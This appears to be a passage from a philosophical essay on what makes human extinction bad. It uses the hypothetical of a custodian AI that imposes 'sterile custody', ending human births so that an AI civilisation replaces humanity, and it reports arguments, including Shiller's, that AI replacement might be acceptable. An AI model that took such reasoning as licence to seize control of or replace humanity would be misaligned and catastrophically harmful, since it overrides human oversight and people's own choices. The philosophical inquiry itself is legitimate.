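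Killing everyone painlessly and then creating the same AIs would be worth A, only L less than the ordinary future. On the total view, the deaths of existing people are usually a tiny part of what makes extinction bad, but here they are all of it. So on both the total view and strict presentism, the loss from killing everyone is L, and sterile custody prevents all of it.

This agreement holds only if the AIs' lives add up to almost exactly F. If they add up to 1 percent less, the shortfall is about 1,500 times L, and sterile custody averts less than 0.1 percent of the loss. If they add up to 1 percent more, killing everyone and creating the AIs is better, on the total view, than an ordinary human future.

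The result also depends on the AIs existing in place of people who would otherwise have lived. If the custodian would create just as many AIs alongside a growing human population, the ban on births still loses all of F, however well the AIs live.

Mogensen notes that digital minds could be easy to copy and might have lives far better or far worse than any animal's. The custodian could therefore make A larger than F by creating an immense number of AIs whose lives were barely worth living, which is the repugnant conclusion again. In a paper that Queen's University summarises, the philosopher Owen Clifton makes the related objection that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so adding up happiness doesn't explain why losing a utopian future would be much worse than losing a dystopian one.

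### Does the utilitarian case for delaying AI depend on a preference for humans?

Many people who want to slow AI development argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone some benefits. If so, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a long delay.

The same critic replies that this reasoning applies better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build another civilisation, but AIs that displaced humanity might build one themselves. A utilitarian who counts all well-being equally, whoever has it, can't treat that future as empty. She needs another premise to show that it would be much worse than a human future, such as that AIs would not be conscious or would have bad lives. The critic says that advocates of delay rarely defend such a premise, and that many of them favour theories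 of mind on which AIs could well be conscious, so their usual argument seems to depend on a preference for the human species.

The critic also compares replacement by AIs to the normal succession of generations, in which everyone alive eventually dies and others take over. The comparison fits sterile custody better than a violent takeover, because the custodian lets everyone live out their lives.

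If replacing humans with AIs would make the future only a little worse, the case for delay depends mainly on the interests of people now alive, which may favour speed, as in Bostrom's models. The critic supposes that pausing AI for a decade would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 680 million people, or 8 percent of the population, would die during the pause, and faster medical progress might have saved them. One opponent accepted that a pause would be bad if future lives did not count and the pause reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction.

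Opponents also say that the burden of proof is on the critic, because it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one when AIs might have no moral value at all. The critic answers that the uncertainty runs both ways, because an AI civilisation could also be far more valuable. This is true of how many AIs there would be and how happy they could become, but doubt about consciousness counts only against the AIs, because we already know that people are conscious. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AIs have any experiences, and that if they do, their lives add up to F. Sterile custody then preserves about 10 percent of the ordinary future's value on average, so the average loss is only about a tenth smaller than if the planet were lifeless.

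Another objection is that AIs would probably not care about the things humans care about, so their world would be worse by human standards. A critic of this objection asks whose standards these are, since people disagree and every generation hands over to successors with somewhat different values. Its defenders reply that shared genes and culture give people much more in common with their grandchildren than with AIs. The critic is less sure, because the AIs that actually exist will have learned from human data.

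For a utilitarian, the AIs' values matter only through their effect on well-being. An AI that didn't care about well-being would have no reason to create happy minds, and might create miserable ones if they were useful. This is a good reason to doubt that a real takeover would lead to a happy AI civilisation, but it does not show that such a civilisation would be worse than a human one if it did arise.

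One opponent accepts a preference for human civilisation over an AI civilisation that killed everyone. This preference may partly be a reaction to the killing, which sterile custody avoids. Anyone who would still prefer humans without the killing, even if the AIs were equally happy, needs a reason other than total well-being.

### Definitions on which humanity survives

Some definitions of humanity imply that humanity does not go extinct if an AI civilisation continues after the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. If extinction means that humanity exists at one time and not at a later one, humanity survives on Bostrom's definition. It also survives on Greaves and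 MacAskill's, as long as AIs made by the custodian count as our descendants.

The two definitions may differ on whether the archivists count as humanity. Taken literally, Bostrom's requires intelligence but not experience, so it would include sufficiently intelligent archivists even if they experienced nothing. Greaves and MacAskill's definition would exclude such archivists if moral status requires experience.

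Two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction and still want opposite things. One may want to protect *Homo sapiens*, while the other is happy for a better successor to replace it. According to Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for AIs if their lives would be much better than ours. Sterile custody would be a fairly gentle way to do this, since it lets existing people live out their lives.

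Finneron-Burns prefers a narrower definition of humanity. She imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every human life is wretched. In both cases the species survives, but she thinks humanity has ended. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The AIs lack human bodies, so on her account an AI civilisation is no better than human extinction.

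Finneron-Burns draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies should matter. From a cosmic point of view, it may make no difference which species reasons and makes music, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans. This makes the preference for humans understandable, but it also makes it depend on the people who have it. A presentist can already count that preference as a wish of the living. It is harder to see why it would still make a world without humans worse after the last of them had died.

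Choosing a definition doesn't settle how bad an outcome is. Mogensen imagines billions of minds that began as scans of human brains and have human psychologies and virtual bodies. Many people would regard their world as very different from extinction, even though it contains no human organisms. Mogensen concludes that what we should count as human depends on why we care about humanity's survival.

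### Keeping what is already valuable

One possible reason to care whether humanity survives is that it has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Frick (2017) argues for this view in *On the survival of humanity* and holds that the right response to such value is to sustain it. This explains why someone might want humanity to last for millions of years without wanting as many people as possible, just as a person who loves a great painting wants it to survive but doesn't need a thousand more.

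On this view, both the lifeless planet and the archive lose humanity entirely. The archive keeps works of art, which may themselves have final value, but the beings who could make or understand them are gone.

The AI civilisation is harder to judge. Finneron-Burns reports that Frick attributes humanity's special value to its capacities for language, rational thought, moral understanding, art and science, and to its sense of history. The AIs could have all of these. But Frick's view is conservative in a sense Mogensen takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. On this view, replacing humanity with equally capable AIs would still be a loss, like cutting down an ancient forest and planting a finer one.

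Another of Frick's examples makes the AIs look more like heirs. He imagines human generations that follow one another without knowing that any earlier generation existed. Humans survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost. AIs who had studied human history and continued human traditions would preserve something those humans lacked.

Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument moves between valuing humans and valuing humanity. We can value individual humans and cherish each one without making more, as the custodian does. But humanity as a whole is like a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow as old ones die. Frick can reply that he means humanity as a whole, but he then has to say how many people are enough. If a small, flourishing population would do, the custodian could prevent most of this loss by allowing a few thousand people to have children.

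In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) raises a problem for any view that gives humanity value beyond the welfare of its members. He starts with a future in which every life is barely worth living, and replaces these lives one at a time with lives barely not worth living. If only welfare counts, the future becomes worse than extinction as soon as the bad outweighs the good. If humanity has additional value, more lives must be replaced before that happens, so some futures with more misery than happiness are still better than extinction. Fanciullo argues that defenders of such a view can avoid this conclusion only by placing arbitrary limits on when the additional value counts.

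A defender could accept the result if the additional value is modest, since many people think that knowledge or great art is worth some suffering. But she would still have to say how much suffering. Similarly, she would have to say how much happier than humans the AIs would need to be to make up for humanity's absence.

Samuel Scheffler, who predicted widespread dismay in an infertile world, sees a close connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that our existing attachments give us strong reasons to want human generations to continue, and that these reasons don't depend on a duty to promote the good. Extinction would end singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, along with nearly everything else people care about.

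If humanity leaves behind a lifeless planet, singing, joking and friendship all end. If it leaves only an archive, recordings of songs survive but nobody sings. If it leaves an AI civilisation, the only things lost are those the AIs fail to carry on. They could tell jokes and form friendships, though perhaps not in any way we would recognise. Human culture may also become unrecognisable after ten million years, so a future in which people keep having children would not reliably preserve what we value either.

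In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) argues that our dependence on people living after us is less closely tied to this conservative attitude than Scheffler supposes. Valuing something also doesn't always mean wanting it to last indefinitely, since someone can love a festival and be glad it ends on Sunday.

Another difficulty is that reasons based on attachment belong to particular people. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that extinction is bad mainly for the last few generations, whose projects it cuts short. The universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so some generation must suffer this loss, and postponing extinction only changes which one. If that is right, much of what Scheffler describes belongs in d, the harm to the living, rather than being an impersonal loss. But according to Fanciullo, Scheffler also thinks we have reasons to preserve humanity that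 don't depend on anyone's attachments. Those reasons are closer to Frick's and face the same objections.

### Finishing what people have started

Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that views like Scheffler's give too little importance to progress. If all that matters is preserving what people value, culture might as well stand still. He develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that it would be a shame for humanity's story to end with some of its long-term projects unfinished.

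Knutzen distinguishes between *perpetuation-value*, the value of continuing something, and *progress-value*, the value of bringing a project closer to a worthwhile goal. Art may be worth continuing but has no obvious end point. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so people can move closer to completing it. He compares such projects to a relay race in which the whole team wins, including runners who died before the finish.

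He doesn't think all unfinished work gives us a reason to keep humanity going. Feeding everyone is more urgent than finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, but nobody would need food if humanity ended. The search for other life could still be a reason for humanity to continue.

Progress-value also differs from total well-being. Knutzen imagines a case in which scientific discoveries make no future person better off, and still thinks making them would be meaningful. This value is limited, because a completed project needs no more work. If the custodian helped the last generation complete science within their lifetimes, no progress-value would be lost even in the case of the lifeless planet.

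If science is still incomplete when the last human dies, it ends there if the planet is left lifeless or with only an archive that stores old results. The archive's machines could continue the research, but if understanding requires a conscious mind, they could produce a correct theory that nobody understood. An AI civilisation might finish the work sooner than humans would have. Knutzen describes human beings carrying the baton forward, so it is debatable whether the AIs would count as part of that effort. It seems reasonable to count them, since they would be working on our questions with our results.

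Knutzen himself raises the main worry about his view. Suppose people form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it and the participants get nothing from it. This seems pointless, and progress that benefits nobody might be pointless in the same way. Knutzen answers that science, unlike the chain of lights, aims at something valuable and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. The point about meaning works less well against the ban, since the last generation could find meaning in science without anyone finishing it.

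Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, objects that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, it gives us reasons to prevent extinction that are quite different from those Knutzen describes. On Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life, people can find meaning in activities they never complete, such as making art or helping others. If the same is true of humanity, the meaning lost through extinction need not be limited to unfinished tasks.

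### Several losses instead of one

The table shows what each view counts as lost compared with an ordinary human future, leaving aside any effect on people now alive.

| View | Lifeless planet | Archive | AI civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict presentism | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total view | All later human well-being | All later human well-being | Nothing, if the AIs' well-being is as great |
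| Finneron-Burns on humanity | Humanity | Humanity | Humanity |
| Frick on final value | Humanity's own value | Humanity's own value, though artworks survive | Humanity's own value, unless the AIs count as its continuation |
| Scheffler on lasting value | Nearly everything people value | Valued activities, but not valued objects | Whatever the AIs don't carry on |
| Knutzen on unfinished projects | Further progress | Further progress, unless unconscious research counts | Little or nothing, if the AIs continue the projects |

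In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) defends the simpler view that extinction is bad only because of lost potential well-being and any harm to the living. He denies that it is bad in itself, partly because extinction now would be better than a million years of lives not worth living. But that could be true even if humanity has value of its own, because enough suffering can outweigh that value.

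If Da Silva is right, human extinction involves no impersonal loss when an AI civilisation continues with as much well-being as a human future would have had. Anyone who still sees a loss must be counting something other than well-being. "The impersonal contribution" to extinction's badness can therefore refer to several quantities, and sterile custody measures a different one in each version of the case.

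How much is lost by ending births depends on what follows the last human. If the planet is lifeless afterwards, the loss consists of well-being, humanity's own value, the things people value and unfinished projects. If an archive remains, the loss is the same, minus whatever books and paintings are worth when nobody will ever see them. If an equally happy AI civilisation continues human culture and science, the only loss is the value of the successors being human.

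People may disagree widely about how bad the absence of humans would be. Suppose the same AI civilisation follows whether the custodian bans births or kills everyone. Someone who thinks the absence of humans is a tenth as bad as the living losing all their remaining years must then conclude that sterile custody averts about 91 percent of the badness of killing everyone. If they think it is ten times as bad, the figure is about 9 percent.
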